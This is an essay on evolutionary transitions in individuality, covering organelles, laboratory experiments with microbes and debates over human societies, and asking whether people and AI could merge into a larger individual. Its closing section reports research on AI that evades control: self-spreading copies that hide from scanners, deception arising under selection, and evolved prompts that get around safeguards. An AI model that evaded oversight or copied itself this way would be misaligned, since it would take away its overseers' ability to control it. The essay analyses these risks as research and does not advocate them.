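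Plastids, the organelles of photosynthesis, have disappeared completely in only two well-documented cases. The parasite *Cryptosporidium* survives without them by getting what it needs from its host. *Hematodinium*, a parasite of crustaceans, had second versions of the necessary chemical pathways elsewhere in the cell.

### When a part becomes dispensable

A part that joins a larger individual ordinarily becomes subordinate to it. Whether the part also becomes vestigial depends on whether something else can do its work or the whole stops needing that work. Animals' mitochondria have been under the nucleus's control for well over a billion years and are still needed.

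A young organelle fits the same pattern. In 2024 Tyler Coale and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium inside the ocean alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* had become an organelle, the nitroplast. It divides in step with the alga's other organelles and imports proteins that the alga's nucleus encodes. The partnership is probably about 100 million years old, and the nitroplast still has over a thousand genes. It turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use, which no complex cell is known to do with its own genes. Its free-living relatives photosynthesize, but the nitroplast has lost much of the equipment for that and relies on the alga's photosynthesis for carbon.

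By this reasoning, people's prospects inside a human–AI individual would depend less on who was in charge than on whether machines could get what people supplied from another source. In Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, people supply energy, bodies and reproduction. Oxymonads' ancestors acquired the right bacterial genes and then settled in animal guts, both by chance, and few other lineages have been so lucky. Companies, by contrast, look for substitutes for human work on purpose, so the rarity of complete loss among organelles is only weak evidence that it would be rare among people.

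### Few cases, and only survivors

The mitochondrion gets so much attention partly because there are few other examples. All animal and plant cells descend from the same merger, so all the mitochondria alive today count as a single case.

Some biologists had proposed a second case, in which the remnants in *Giardia* and its relatives came from a different bacterium. Záhonová, Doležal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* by tracing the ancestry of the proteins in those remnants. Of the 87 groups of related proteins they could analyse, 14 (about 16%) pointed specifically to alphaproteobacteria, compared with about 0.5% of the groups in the ancestral genome as a whole. This supports a single origin for the remnants and other mitochondria. The same article lists plastids, nitroplasts and a couple of lesser-known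 organelles as products of other mergers, so there are still only a handful of known mergers. The three oxymonads without mitochondria probably inherited a single loss from a common ancestor.

The order of events is also uncertain. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Christopher Kay and colleagues (2025) used genetic differences to estimate when certain genes duplicated. They concluded that the host already had a nucleus, an internal skeleton and the machinery for engulfing things between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, and that the mitochondrion came later. One of the researchers, Philip Donoghue, says in NIOZ's *Complex life developed earlier than previously thought, Nature study reveals* that the mitochondrion arrived at the same time as the first substantial rise in atmospheric oxygen.

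If the bacterium joined a cell that already had a control centre, the complex cell is a weaker precedent for a newcomer such as AI taking control.

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the dates may be wrong. The new partner would have exposed the host's genes to harmful forms of oxygen, causing more mutations and strong selection for repair. The host's genes would then have changed unusually fast, and the method could overestimate how much time had passed. No living lineage preserves an intermediate stage that could show whether the dates are right.

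The surviving cases are also a biased sample. Many early partnerships may have ended with the host digesting its guest, the guest killing its host or the two separating, and those would have left little or no trace. So nobody can tell from the surviving cases how often a microbe that moves into another becomes essential to it.

Complete losses are easy to miss as well. Záhonová and colleagues found no genes in oxymonads that they could trace specifically to the mitochondrion's ancestor. Their method found only five such groups of genes in the ancestral genome of the wider group that includes oxymonads, so it may have missed a few in oxymonads themselves. If no recognisable trace is left, biologists know that oxymonads once had mitochondria only because their relatives still have remnants. If those relatives had died out, oxymonads would look as if their ancestors had never had mitochondria.

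## Laboratory experiments: joining separate lineages

Ancient partnerships that failed left almost no trace, but in a laboratory researchers can count the failures. They can also remove whatever holds the partners together and see whether the partnership survives.

### Red and green bacteria

The experiment that Rainey cites in support of inherited AI devices used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of both into each of 60 wells in a plastic plate, creating communities that looked yellow. After 48 hours they chose 30 communities and discarded the rest. They started two new communities from each of the 30 in a fresh plate, using about 100 cells for each new community. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or ten weeks.

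In one version they chose the 30 communities at random. Green cells grew faster than red ones and took over every community. Even if green had multiplied only 10% more than red in each cycle, its share would have risen from half to about 97% in 35 cycles. In the other version they kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mix, and mixed communities survived to the end because selection among communities overrode green's advantage within each one.

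The result is clear, but it doesn't show that the communities had become individuals. A random sample of 100 cells from an even mix typically misses an even split by about five percentage points, and the green strain then grows faster. Rogers and McConnell corrected these errors from outside by discarding the worst half of the communities every two days. Rainey predicts that longer selection would produce cells whose interactions keep the mix even, but the experiment did not show this, or that either strain had come to need the other.

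### A model in which heredity outlasts the scaffold

Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues simulated the effects of longer selection in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (2020). Their model has 1,000 communities of red and blue cells. Each community starts from 15 cells, and red cells initially divide faster. In every generation the program removes the 200 communities furthest from an equal mix and replaces them with offspring of the others. Mutations change how fast cells divide and how strongly they suppress cells of the other colour.

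When the program removed communities at random, the mixed ones disappeared within ten generations. When it selected for colour, the communities changed in three stages:

1. For a few tens of generations, most communities were far too red. Mixed ones persisted only because chance kept producing a few and selection kept them.
2. Cells evolved to divide faster, so communities filled up before the end of each generation. The final mix then depended more on how the cells competed when crowded than on how fast they divided.
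3. The competition between colours evolved until it corrected errors. A community that started with too much red ended with less, and one with too little ended with more.

The average community reached the target by generation 7,000. The team then stopped selecting for colour, and heredity persisted without this scaffold. Communities of the original cells lost one colour in fewer than ten generations, while the evolved communities stayed mixed. With mutation switched on, they stayed mixed for more than 200 generations, but mutations eventually destroyed the correcting mechanism.

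The model also suggests why ten weeks might be too short to see this in real bacteria. Its communities began to resemble their parents more closely from about generation 1,000, which would take five and a half years at 48 hours per generation. This is only a rough guide, because the timing depends on the growth and mutation rates the team chose. In a version where cells divided quickly from the start, communities needed only 300 generations to reach the right mix.

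Although the team had selected only for an equal mix, red cells in the evolved communities grew almost as if the blue cells were absent, and the number of blue cells adjusted to the number of red cells. This fits Rainey's warning that selection on a human–AI whole could put either partner in charge. However, the blue cells were not dispensable, since they still made up half of each community.

### Bacterial mats with a life cycle

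In other experiments, researchers have tried to turn groups of related cells into individuals. When *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in still broth, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. New mutants then arise that don't make glue. These cheats benefit from the mat without supporting it, and eventually it collapses.

*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which mats reproduced through their cheats. A single glue-making type founded each mat, which had six days to grow, stay intact and produce some cheats. The researchers moved only the cheats to a fresh vial, where some of their descendants had to mutate back into glue-makers within three days. One colony of the most common glue-making type then founded the next mat.

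In a first attempt, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation, mainly because the mats didn't produce enough cheats in time. The team then arranged 120 lines in 15 sets of eight and replaced each line that failed with a randomly chosen survivor from the same set. About five of the eight lines in each set failed per generation, but every set had living lines after ten generations. The evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors did, and produced the cells needed for the next stage earlier and more reliably.

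The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A faulty DNA-repair gene made its cells prone to miscopy a run of seven identical letters in a gene that controls the glue. An extra letter turned glue production off, and losing that letter turned it on again. The cells could therefore move between the two stages much faster than if they had depended on new mutations elsewhere in the genome.

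As a control, the team founded new mats from glue-makers instead of cheats. These lines also improved, but so did their individual cells, and fewer of the mats produced cheats. Selection among groups was therefore not enough to produce the new life cycle. In the lines with two stages, the mats left more offspring but contained fewer cells. Bourrat and colleagues, who included three of the original researchers, later rejected this comparison between mat offspring and cell numbers because of its mismatched timescales.

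In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025), researchers continued the most successful line for ten more generations and compared it with a copy in which they had disabled the switch by repairing the faulty gene. In ordinary vials, lines with the switch seldom died out, while lines without it often did. In wider vials, where mats collapsed more easily, all the lines without the switch would have died out by the third generation if one had not acquired a mutation in a different repair gene. The mutation made switching easy again, and that line's descendants replaced all the other lines.

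But the lines that already had the switch got worse in ordinary vials after the third generation. So few lines died that selection acted mostly on the cells within each line, and traits that had helped the groups began to weaken. The cells were not permanently committed to group life, and they seem to have kept their adaptations to it only while groups kept dying.

### Snowflake yeast

Brewer's yeast normally lives as single cells. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations in shaken tubes. Once a day they let the cells settle for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to a new tube. They later used a brief spin in a centrifuge to save time. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days branching clusters called snowflakes dominated all ten populations.

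Snowflake yeast form clusters because new cells stay attached to their mother cells. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that a single mutation can cause this. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base, so each new cluster passes through a bottleneck of one cell. The cluster's shape therefore limits conflict among its cells without any policing.

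The clusters also evolved as wholes. When the researchers selected more strongly for sinking, clusters grew larger before releasing offspring. Some cells began to die early, creating weak points where small branches could break off, so a large cluster could produce more offspring. These cells never made up more than about 2% of a cluster, but they are a simple case of parts giving up reproduction for the whole.

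Snowflakes had a 34% advantage over single cells when the researchers selected for sinking, and apparently a 10% disadvantage when they did not. But when the team kept three snowflake populations for 35 transfers without that selection, they found that no single-celled strain took over. The cells still did not need the group to survive. When the researchers separated clusters with an enzyme, single cells survived and grew into new snowflakes.

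Ratcliff's group has continued a version of the experiment for 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports that within 600 days, five populations whose cells could not use oxygen evolved clusters that were about 20,000 times larger and visible to the naked eye. Clusters of this size should have trouble getting nutrients to their inner cells, but *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* found that the yeast's metabolism makes the surrounding liquid flow, which lets large clusters keep growing exponentially.

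Within the first 50 days, yeast with twice the usual number of chromosomes also became dominant in all ten populations that Tong and colleagues studied. The extra chromosomes make cells larger. To see whether these changes could be undone, the team took yeast from day 1,000 and grew 40 populations for 70 days on a solid surface, which favours small clusters. Most evolved smaller clusters. In 22 of them the cells lost some of the extra DNA, and nine returned to roughly the original amount. A return to single cells would have been harder, because the researchers had started the experiment by deleting the gene that lets yeast cells separate.

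A green alga has also kept living in groups for a while after the original cause was removed. In *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, algae that had evolved swimming, multicellular forms in thickened liquid kept those forms for 70 generations after they were returned to normal liquid.

New groups can also attract free riders. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a single-celled strain of another yeast that evolved alongside snowflake clusters. Its cells stick to the clusters, sink with them and grow faster than they do. They benefit from the group but reproduce separately, as AI software could in a partnership with people.

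### Jeon's amoebae

The clearest case of dependence comes from a partnership between two different kinds of organism. In 1966 the biologist Kwang Jeon found that bacteria had infected a laboratory strain of *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled organism. Many of the amoebae died, and the rest grew slowly. Jeon kept the survivors alive, and over the following years they recovered, although each still contained tens of thousands of bacteria.

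Jeon then moved nuclei between cells to test whether the amoebae needed the bacteria, as he described in *Development of cellular dependence on infective organisms* (1972) and later work. A nucleus from an infected amoeba could not keep a cell alive if the rest of the cell came from an uninfected one, unless live bacteria were also present. Jeon later infected fresh amoebae, which became dependent on the bacteria after about 200 generations, or 18 months. Amoebae that lost their bacteria died unless they were injected with new ones in time. The bacteria were less dependent on their particular hosts, since they could also live in other strains of amoeba.

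An enzyme that many chemical reactions in the cell rely on may be part of the explanation. In 2004 Taeck Jeon and Kwang Jeon reported that infection turned off the amoeba's usual gene for this enzyme and turned on a second one, leaving about half the normal activity. The usual gene was still intact in the infected strain, so dependence began without the loss of that gene, whereas lost genes are a large part of why mitochondria can't leave their cells.

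The infection killed the amoebae that coped badly, and the survivors passed bacteria to both daughter cells whenever they divided. This was enough to make the amoebae unable to live without bacteria that had at first harmed them, even though nobody had selected amoebae for their ability to cooperate with the bacteria. This dependence doesn't show that the amoebae were better off than before the infection.

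### Bacteria implanted in a fungus

Gabriel Giger, Julia Vorholt and colleagues deliberately started a partnership between a bacterium and a fungus in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi* (2024). They used a very fine hollow needle to inject bacteria into living cells of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus*. When they injected *E. coli*, the fungus built internal walls that sealed the bacteria off. A second species, *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, got into a small share of the fungus's spores and so reached the next generation.

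This second species was an unusually promising partner because it naturally lives inside other strains of the same fungus, but spores that contained it germinated poorly at first. The researchers labelled the bacteria with a fluorescent protein, sorted the spores by machine, and grew each new generation only from spores that carried the bacteria. Over about ten rounds, germination improved greatly and mutations accumulated in the fungus. The bacteria also made a toxin in their new host that the fungus could not make on its own.

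After ten rounds of selection, the implanted strain carried the bacteria more easily but had not become dependent on them, since it could still produce healthy spores without them. In the natural partnership, the fungus cannot form spores without its bacteria.

### From microbes to people and AI

The experiment with red and green bacteria shows that outside selection can override the interests of the parts. Yellow communities had no natural advantage over green ones. They left descendants because two people had decided to keep the yellow ones. A government that controlled which human–AI pairs could have children could likewise select a trait that helped neither the people nor the AI.

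Selection would also have to be extremely strict. Half of the red and green communities left no descendants in each cycle, and more than half of the lines in the first mat experiment failed in each generation. Under comparable selection on people, about half of all families would have no descendants because of how they worked with their AI. The later mat experiment suggests that milder selection might not preserve traits that help the whole at the expense of its parts.

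The researchers also kept cells from moving between wells, so every community had exactly one parent community. Doulcier and colleagues leave movement between communities out of their model and list it as a question for later work. A human–AI pair would have to remain distinct even though human children have two parents, usually from different families, and people constantly pick up software and habits from strangers.

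Time is another obstacle. Heredity began to improve in the model only after 1,000 generations, which would take humans 27,000 years at 27 years per generation. AI systems can change much faster, so they would probably do most of the adjusting.

Jeon's amoebae are the most worrying precedent, because they became dependent without anyone selecting for it. But dependence took about 200 generations, even though the amoebae inherited their bacteria at every division. For people, 200 generations would be more than 5,000 years. People could come to rely on AI much sooner by learning to use it and forgetting how to manage without it. Their children would not automatically inherit that dependence, and could in principle still learn the skills their parents had lost.

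## Studies of human societies: are people already parts of a larger individual?

Unless people already belong to a larger individual, they would have to be joined into one before AI could become part of it. Stearns (2007), in *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*, suggested that humans are somewhere in between, having started but not completed a transition from individual to group.

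In a 2023 theme issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions B*, some contributors argued that a human transition in individuality had happened long ago, and others that it was under way. The editors, Carmel and colleagues, placed a sceptic's paper last because they considered the field "still largely speculative". In that paper, *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) compared human societies with bodies, ant colonies and other products of earlier transitions. He argued that human societies differ from these in their boundaries, in how selection acts on them, in their division of labour and in what has happened to their members. McShea takes no firm position on whether societies are individuals, and allows that they may have become individuals by some other route.

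### Fuzzy boundaries

Stearns thought the human transition may have stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy". Waring and Wood (2021) summarise two of the reasons in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*. Migration makes groups genetically more alike and trade makes them depend on one another, and both weaken selection between groups.

Even a little migration can stop selection between groups from spreading cooperation. In the earlier example of the Price equation, one group had 80% cooperators and the other had 20%, and the cooperators' overall share rose from 0.5 to 0.531. If a random tenth of each group first moves to the other, the groups start at 74% and 26%. The between-group term then falls from 0.077 to 0.049, the within-group loss grows from 0.046 to 0.055, and the cooperators' share drops to 0.494. Forager bands were probably at least this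 open, since Carmel describes people moving frequently between bands within a tribe.

McShea doubts that most human groups are distinct enough for selection to act on them. On this view, a thing exists to the extent that its elements are well connected to each other and less well connected to anything outside. Chocolates in a box stop being separate things if they melt and run together. A modern person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, each with members who also belong to other groups. Families extend across villages, and professions and religions extend across countries. An army's chain of command is a different kind of hierarchy, because sergeants are not inside captains the way cells are inside a body.

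McShea calls these judgements impressionistic. Researchers could test them by mapping who interacts with whom and comparing the result with the connections among cells. McShea warns that a nation might be less of a unit than people imagine, and a family more of one.

### Larger and more specialised societies

Carmel made the most systematic attempt to measure progress towards a human transition. Carmel and Ayelet Shavit had earlier compared the origins of multicellular organisms and insect colonies. In both, the group grew by many orders of magnitude, its members specialised, and early on they lost the ability to live apart. Carmel then looked for the same changes in human societies over the past 12,000 years, using the largest political unit at each time.

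| Time | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | Forager bands | 25–40 in a band | 2–4 |
| About 8,600 years ago | Çatalhöyük, Anatolia | At least 3,500 | No sign of an increase |
| 5,800–5,100 years ago | Uruk, Mesopotamia | About 40,000, or 90,000 with its surroundings | More than 10 |
| 5,100–3,900 years ago | Egypt | About 0.9 million at unification | More than 60 by the end |
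| From 2,500 years ago | Persian and Roman empires | Tens of millions | Several hundred in Rome |
| Recent decades | China; United States for occupations | Over a billion | 5,412 on one official list |

The increase is enormous, but the method guaranteed some of it. Carmel recorded only new highs and left out collapses, so the size of the largest society could never fall in the data. Carmel also grants that each trend could have happened without a transition in individuality. A large market, for example, lets people specialise whether or not the market is a unit of selection.

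Specialisation in human societies is also unusual. In bodies and insect colonies, the first division of labour is between members that reproduce and members that don't, and it appears in those with only hundreds of members. Human societies have thousands of occupations but no reproductive caste, even with a billion people. McShea cites a study of thousands of colonial and social species, which found that specialised reproducers tend to come before other specialists. Coral colonies have neither kind of specialist, while colonies of bryozoans, which are small marine animals, have both.

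Human specialists can also change jobs, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. A fireman occasionally becomes a pianist, and a woman can do most other kinds of work while pregnant or raising children. McShea concedes that this flexible division of labour may be better than the permanent kind that earlier transitions produced.

Carmel, drawing on Eva Jablonka, answers that societies can become more complex when their members merely change their behaviour. Nobody has to die or have fewer children, so a cultural transition doesn't need a reproductive caste. Societies may well have changed this way, but this makes the comparison with bodies and hives less useful, because bodies and hives became individuals through differences in reproduction.

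Carmel hypothesizes that human society is in the early phase of a socio-cultural transition in individuality. He predicts that as societies become more complex, they will control their members more, meet more of their basic needs, win more legal conflicts with them, and protect them better from the climate, so that population depends less on it. The first prediction has already met some opposition. Nejad Kourki cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who found that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, developed sophisticated social systems with much less central control than later states. More control would also be weak evidence for the hypothesis, since a government can gain power over people for many other reasons.

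### Growth without offspring

Carmel's third criterion, inseparability, means that neither individuals nor small subgroups can leave and survive entirely on their own. A few members of a forager band could, with luck, start a new band, because most people had most of the necessary skills. In Mesopotamian cities, potters, weavers and officials already depended on one another, and Carmel treats inseparability as nearly complete from then on. This is an inference from specialisation, because there are no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past.

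It also creates a problem for Carmel's hypothesis. A honeybee colony reproduces when a queen and some of the workers leave and establish a colony that can survive without the old one. If no subgroup of a human society can do this, the society can't reproduce by splitting. Carmel counts even the ancient Greek colonies around the Mediterranean as inseparable, since they stayed in contact with their parent cities. Forager bands could probably reproduce as groups, but their members could leave. In modern states people find it much harder to live apart from society, and the states seldom produce new ones. Over 12,000 years, human societies seem to have come closer to meeting one condition for individuality, that members depend on the group, and moved further from meeting another, that the group can reproduce.

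Rainey argues that human societies do not leave offspring societies as beehives leave new hives. To become more hive-like, Rainey says, a society would need a single reproductive lineage, the equivalent of a queen. Everyone outside that lineage would serve only to support it. The society's members would then be close relatives and have fewer conflicts, and its offspring societies would resemble it. Rainey calls this an "infinitely remote possibility" and says that people today would find the result horrific.

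McShea accepts that societies sometimes divide or send out colonies, as Western states did in recent centuries, but thinks they mostly succeed by growing or by lasting. Selection can act on growth and persistence too. For example, a stand of aspen that spreads quickly over a hillside displaces slower ones without producing seeds. But this kind of selection is slow to build complex features. In a population of reproducing individuals, selection acts on many variants at once, while a growing or long-lived individual can accumulate useful changes only within itself.

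Even if every society had produced successors once a century since the rise of Uruk, there would have been only about 58 generations. The simulated communities of red and blue cells took about 1,000 generations to begin resembling their parents more closely. Societies might need fewer generations than cells do, because people can change a society's rules on purpose. But in that case human planning, rather than selection among societies, would cause much of the change.

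Nejad Kourki reports a similar objection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny about foragers. Each community competed with only a few others, and communities lasted a long time, yet people adapted to new conditions fairly quickly. Selection between communities would be faster if population growth or immigration counted as success, but Sterelny replies that "large trees are not thereby fitter for having more cells".

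### Culture as the main system of inheritance

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood think the sceptics should look at cultural inheritance rather than genetic inheritance. Stearns was concerned with genetic differences between groups, which migration erases. Cultural differences can survive migration, because an immigrant's children can learn the local language and customs. Cultural groups can therefore keep competing while their genes mix, and one way of life can replace another without anyone dying.

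Waring and Wood reviewed the evidence on how genes and culture have influenced each other. For nearly two million years, stone tools hardly changed, probably because genes limited what early humans could learn. Later, culture increasingly drove genetic change. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people who could digest milk as adults. Culture can also solve a problem before genes adapt to it, which Waring and Wood call cultural pre-emption. A Caesarean section saves a woman who might have died in childbirth, and her daughter may be slightly more likely to need one too. Waring and Wood expect the share of useful information that people inherit through culture to keep rising.

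Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, the preprint of a paper that appeared in *BioScience* in 2025, explain culture's advantage with a standard equation from animal breeding:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time, and h² is its heritability. S is the selection differential, which measures how much the individuals who pass on the trait differ from the average, and G is the generation time. For a genetic trait in humans, G is about 25 years. For a skill that people learn and pass on within a year, G is one year. All else being equal, the skill can change 25 times as fast. Even if its heritability is a fifth as high, it can change five times as fast.

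This part of the argument is strong. Waring and Wood next argue that culture belongs mainly to groups, so a shift from genes to culture must also be a shift from individuals to groups. Their best example is farming. The first farmers were less healthy than foragers, but their states were larger and better armed, and farming societies spread over most of the world. Another example is the hospital, which depends on knowledge and organisation that no single person has. Waring and Wood conclude that the human transition is accelerating but is far from any endpoint.

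They propose two ways to measure it. One is the share of the explained differences between people that is due to culture and not to genes. The other is the share of the differences in people's reproductive success that is due to the groups they belong to:

T = variance in fitness between groups / total variance in fitness

Suppose two countries have equal populations, and people average one surviving child in the first and three in the second. If the variance within each country is 3, the variance between them is 1 and the total is 4, so T is 0.25. A quarter of the variation in fitness comes from which country a person lives in.

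This would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the countries are individuals. The measure counts children, not new countries, so it has the same limitation as multilevel selection 1. The two measures could also move in opposite directions. If the same medical knowledge spread to every country, people's survival would depend more on culture, but the differences between countries would shrink and T would fall. So inheritance could move from genes to culture without individuality moving from people to groups.

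Waring and Wood say that groups need not have permanent or exclusive members as long as they influence survival and reproduction. This is reasonable as an account of how culture affects human evolution, but a school or a health service can influence its users' survival and reproduction without making them parts of it.

### Traditions as the parts

In another version of the cultural argument, the new individual is a group of traditions rather than a society of people. Davison, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Did Human Culture Emerge in a Cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?*, examined the idea that separate animal traditions joined into a "cultural organism", which they call a sociont. In this account, communities of early humans carried the traditions and passed them on together as the communities grew and divided. Supporters date the first socionts to more than half a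 million years ago, and possibly two million.

Dinah Davison and Richard Michod developed the argument in the 2023 theme issue. Hunting large animals requires people to make tools, find prey and process meat. These traditions make little sense separately, so Davison and Michod treat them as specialised parts of an integrated group. They compared the behaviour of chimpanzees and bonobos with two successive kinds of early stone-tool culture and found steps like those by which algae became multicellular.

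This avoids the problem that people have no reproductive caste, because the parts are no longer people. Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like the traits of an individual than like individuals. A way of butchering an animal is something a person or group does, as flying is something a bird does. It is also unclear how large a sociont is meant to be. People and ideas moved between forager bands too easily for a band to be closed, while a whole language group was too loosely organised to act as a unit.

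Bands that grew and divided are still the best candidates for human groups that reproduced. Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives only limited support to the idea that people are already parts of a larger individual. In Davison and Michod's version, a larger cultural individual exists, but people are roughly its hosts, as they are for memes in Blackmore's theory.

### Have human brains shrunk?

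If selection had been turning people into parts, their bodies might have lost some complexity, as the cells of animals and plants did. McShea knows of no comparable data for humans.

The most discussed candidate for such a loss is brain size. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. Brains use a lot of energy, and the team suggested that people could manage with smaller ones once groups stored knowledge and made decisions collectively. They compared humans with ants, in which division of labour and collective problem-solving may affect how large a brain each worker needs.

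Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the past century, leaving few from the period when the shrinkage had supposedly begun. They concluded that brain size had been stable since our species appeared about 300,000 years ago. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk and that the open questions were when and why.

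The reanalysis casts doubt on the date of 3,000 years ago. The proposed cause doesn't fit that date especially well either, because specialised city-states had existed for almost 3,000 years by then, and many people still lived outside states. An older or more gradual decline in brain size remains possible, but it might have other causes. For example, human bodies became smaller in many regions after the last ice age, and smaller bodies tend to have smaller brains.

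Even a well-established decline in brain size would be hard to interpret. McShea compares the number of kinds of parts, and a smaller brain can have all the same kinds as a larger one. McShea also mentions the hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves, which might have left adults with more juvenile brains, but finds none of this conclusive. Ants are also an imperfect model, because most workers leave reproduction to a queen who is usually their close relative. Selection can therefore reduce a worker's abilities if this helps the queen's offspring. A person with reduced abilities would normally be less likely to survive or would have fewer children.

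McShea adds that the human body can still survive alone in the wild, as far as anyone knows, whereas a human cell can't. Most city dwellers would struggle, but mainly because nobody has taught them how to survive there.

### Human societies and the checklist for individuality

Human societies easily meet the first requirement on the checklist, since there have been thousands of them and they differ in language, law and technology. Deciding which groups to count is harder. Among foragers, Sterelny rejects residential bands because they differed too little from one another, and language groups because they did not act as units. Villages and states have clearer borders, but companies, religions and families extend across them.

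New societies sometimes arise from old ones, and they often keep the parent's language and many of its customs. Societies can therefore inherit traits, but they reproduce too rarely for selection among them to have much effect. A society can also renew itself by teaching each new generation, which might provide the kind of memory that Papale and colleagues substitute for heredity. Such teaching helps explain how a society lasts, but selection among societies would still require some to disappear and others to replace them.

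There is better evidence that societies succeed because of how their members work together. The spread of farming states is hard to explain by the qualities of individual farmers, who were in worse health than the foragers they displaced. But these states succeeded mostly by expanding, so they are clearer evidence of selection for growth than of selection for producing offspring societies.

Researchers disagree about the balance between selection within societies and selection among them. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) argues that our ancestors suppressed differences in fitness within their groups so thoroughly that they became "the primate equivalent of a single organism". Waring and Wood, who also believe in a human transition, acknowledge that people within modern societies still differ a great deal in fitness. Even if the first claim is right about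 small bands of the past, it may not hold for a country of a hundred million people.

Societies clearly fail the requirement that the parts cannot reproduce elsewhere. People emigrate, marry foreigners and have children in their new countries. They need a society, but seldom a particular one, whereas a liver cell can't move to another body and help produce a new body. Waring and Wood think stronger competition between groups could change this, because groups might gain by monopolising their members, and the boundaries of overlapping groups might then coincide and become harder to cross. National AI systems that only citizens could use might contribute to this, but to count as a larger individual, a closed country would still have to produce new countries.

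## Studies of AI systems: do they form evolving lineages?

AI could evolve without joining any human group, whether a family, a firm or a country. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that it may soon do so. They worry mainly that AI will displace humans rather than incorporate them.

### What would make AI evolvable

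Developers already copy AI models, change them and abandon the ones that do badly. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* says that evolutionary success for an AI system could mean that people reuse it, deploy it, combine it with other systems or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose).

The paper's central distinction is between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for selection and control copying, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and the variants that spread, persist or get hold of resources become more common. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, selfish replication in such settings reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, "even in very simple systems". Such behaviour does not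 require intelligence; the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate mammals far more complex than itself.

AI could also evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on improvements it acquires during use. Developers can save what a system has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can also save a change as an adapter, a small add-on to an existing model, or merge the weights of two models. The Brighter Side compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from other lineages. Open Forum describes a further step, in which a language model works out what abilities it needs to spread and then finds code that provides them.

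In their paper's most distinctive warning, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say they expect any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI to favor systems that evade control, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Strict but incomplete control selects most strongly for evasion, and some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. If one in 10,000 copies of a self-spreading program can hide from a scanner, and each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones before the survivors multiply back to the original number, hidden copies make up 0.5% of the population after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three. If each sweep deleted only 20% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the hidden ones, the hidden copies would need nearly 80 sweeps to reach half the population.

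The paper goes too far in concluding that control over AI reproduction has to be absolute. If the program had only 1,000 copies, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them could hide, and two quick sweeps would probably delete them all. Smallpox was eradicated even though vaccination never reached everyone. Catching a self-spreading program early may matter as much as catching every copy.

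### Digital organisms and bred programs

The best evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from digital organisms. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray created Tierra, a world where self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray set no goal for the programs, but parasites evolved that skipped the demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and hyperparasites then exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. Tierra started with a program that Ray had written to copy itself, whereas copying began by itself in Google's soup of random code.

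Tierra shows that parasitism can evolve in software without anyone intending it. It is much weaker evidence of how soon this could happen to modern AI. Tierra's programs were tiny, and the computer they ran on let them copy themselves freely. A large AI model needs expensive hardware, and someone would normally notice the cost of running extra copies.

A later system, Avida, was more like selective breeding. Each program had its own protected area of memory, and researchers rewarded programs for solving logic problems. When the researchers let host and parasite programs evolve together, conflict between them repeatedly led to more complex functions.

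AI developers use evolutionary methods too, almost always as breeders who choose the goal. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the instructions that people give to language models and keep the versions that work best. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that reproduced some core ideas of machine learning. Researchers have also used evolution to find prompts that get around a model's safeguards, which is an unfriendly goal but still one that people chose.

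### The Darwin Gödel Machine

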